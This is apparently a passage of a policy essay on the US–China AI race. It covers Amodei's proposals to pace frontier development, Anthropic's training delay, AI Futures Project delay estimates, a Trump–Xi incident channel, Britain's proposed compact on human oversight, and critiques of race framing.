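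Fear of losing the race limits this plan. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's rule as allowing democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei rejected a pause in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He praised the administration's talks with China but also wanted it to maintain export controls.

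Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he estimated that America is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. At best, then, the United States could delay for one year without falling behind, and that would use up its whole lead.

Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the decision on 30 November. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

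Six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. But the company's other research continued in the meantime, so the delay to what its models can do should be much shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
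|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on an uncertain model of how AI research speeds itself up. Even if the true delay were five times as long, Anthropic would have given up only about two weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company made other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

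The legal wait would be a much larger sacrifice. If it applied only to American companies and China kept its pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up 30 to 80 percent of the American lead. A government that took the race seriously would want China to accept the same rule.

Lifland has much the same fear but favors a different policy. His group thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He therefore recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume, but go only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

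In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That adequately defends a delay of a few months. But if Lifland is right that a delay of years is needed, the argument doesn't show how America could get the rest of that time.

### A hotline and a compact

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September 2026. They created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

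The two governments described the result in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing kept the term AI and said "in November". They differed more in tone. Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026).

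An incident channel is valuable if each side fears the other's accidents. It slows neither side down and doesn't require them to reveal how far ahead they are. Cautious rivals would want a channel anyway, so it is a poor test of whether either government believes in a milestone. Neither government was offering the deal in Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader hands over research and the laggard stops. Washington was still restricting China's chips, and Beijing had offered no restraint in return for access to them. The model predicts this when the gap between leader and laggard is unsuitable, but it would also happen if neither government had ever thought of such a deal.

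Britain has little hope of winning the race but would still suffer from a disaster or from dependence on the winner. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

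A country with no real chance of V should want the leading countries to be careful, and Britain's proposal fits that. It is also modest, because none of its four subjects is a limit on speed and a racing government could agree to all of them. Burnham may have judged that America and China would refuse anything stronger, and such a refusal would be a consequence of the race.

### Is "race" the right word?

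Critics' first objection is that nobody has said what the race is for. Bauschard lists a dozen ways to lead in AI, among them cyber defence, robotics, adoption by consumers and technical education. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while another uses AI in more factories and hospitals. On this view, a lead in capability matters if it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't counter. Topping a leaderboard is not enough, especially if a model released the next month could reverse the ranking.

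In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) follows earlier work at RAND and divides the contest into five races. Countries compete to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to sell AI to the rest of the world and to use it for military and intelligence purposes. They also have to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that whoever reaches AGI first will only begin to receive benefits, and that accidents will reduce them. Suppose the first country gains 100 a year from its AI but loses 40 to accidents and disruption, while a second starts two years later and loses only 20. Eight years after the first country starts, their total gains are equal, and from then on the second country is ahead. The example assumes that the leader can't use its two years to stop the other from catching up, which believers in a decisive strategic advantage dispute.

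Others think that talk of a race between nations hides a commercial one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race, and preparing to go public, when its chief executive proposed slowing down. An agreed limit on speed could benefit the leading company. That is a reason to want someone else to design the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea.

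The most serious criticism of race language is that it could bring about the dangers it describes. Bauschard, like Katzke and Futerman, thinks a large American lead could provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

Defenders of race language can argue that the race matters even without a finishing line, because a country whose rival has much better cyber weapons or drones is in danger whether or not anybody ever builds a superintelligence. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he wrote, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard himself accepts that the United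 States can't simply stop while China continues.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. That seems unfair, because the quoted passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard's stronger objection is that drones still have to be manufactured, but China is very good at that. A modest Chinese lead in AI might therefore hurt America more than an equal American lead would help it, so L could be larger than V for the United States even in an ordinary military rivalry.

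The critics are right that "winning" is badly defined, but falling far behind could still be dangerous, as the defenders say. A government can guard against that danger without believing there is a milestone to reach first. It would try to stay close or slightly ahead in the things that matter for its defence, and would have no reason to take big risks to get there first.

### Telling a milestone race from ordinary rivalry

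Many of the signs people cite as evidence that governments are racing to reach transformative AI first would appear even if they were not. Commercial rivals cut corners on safety, military rivals restrict exports, and politicians promise victory in all sorts of contests. Other observations would be stronger evidence.

| Observation | If officials believe in a milestone prize | If the rivalry is ordinary | Conduct so far |
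|---|---|---|---|
| Research with no likely customers | The state pays for it on a large scale | Few people pay for it | No known state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Sales of useful chips to the rival | Refused at almost any price | Open to bargaining | Washington licenses some for a share of the revenue |
| Purchases of chips from the rival | As many as possible, now | Limited to protect domestic suppliers | Beijing discouraged some |
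| The best models | Kept for the state and its research | Sold or published | Mostly sold in America and often published in China, with some held back |
| Computing power as the threshold nears | Moved from customers to research | Follows demand | No public order from either government |

Even these signs could mislead. A laboratory might hold back a model because it is dangerous or too expensive to run, and a state might hide a programme well. If a rival verifiably stopped, a government's response would show whether it had acted only out of fear of losing, but not whether it believed in a milestone.

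Officials might also be unsure whether there is a milestone worth ten years of American output. Suppose they put the chance of one at only 5 percent, and otherwise expect an ordinary rivalry. The expected stakes would still be half a year's output, and raising the chance of winning by one percentage point would still be worth $150 billion. Doubt of that size can't explain why Washington spends so little and sells some of the chips. Its officials might think that more public money would hardly change who wins, or that the chips don't help China much. Or they may fear a Chinese lead as governments usually fear a strong rival, and use the language of a milestone race because it is the strongest available.
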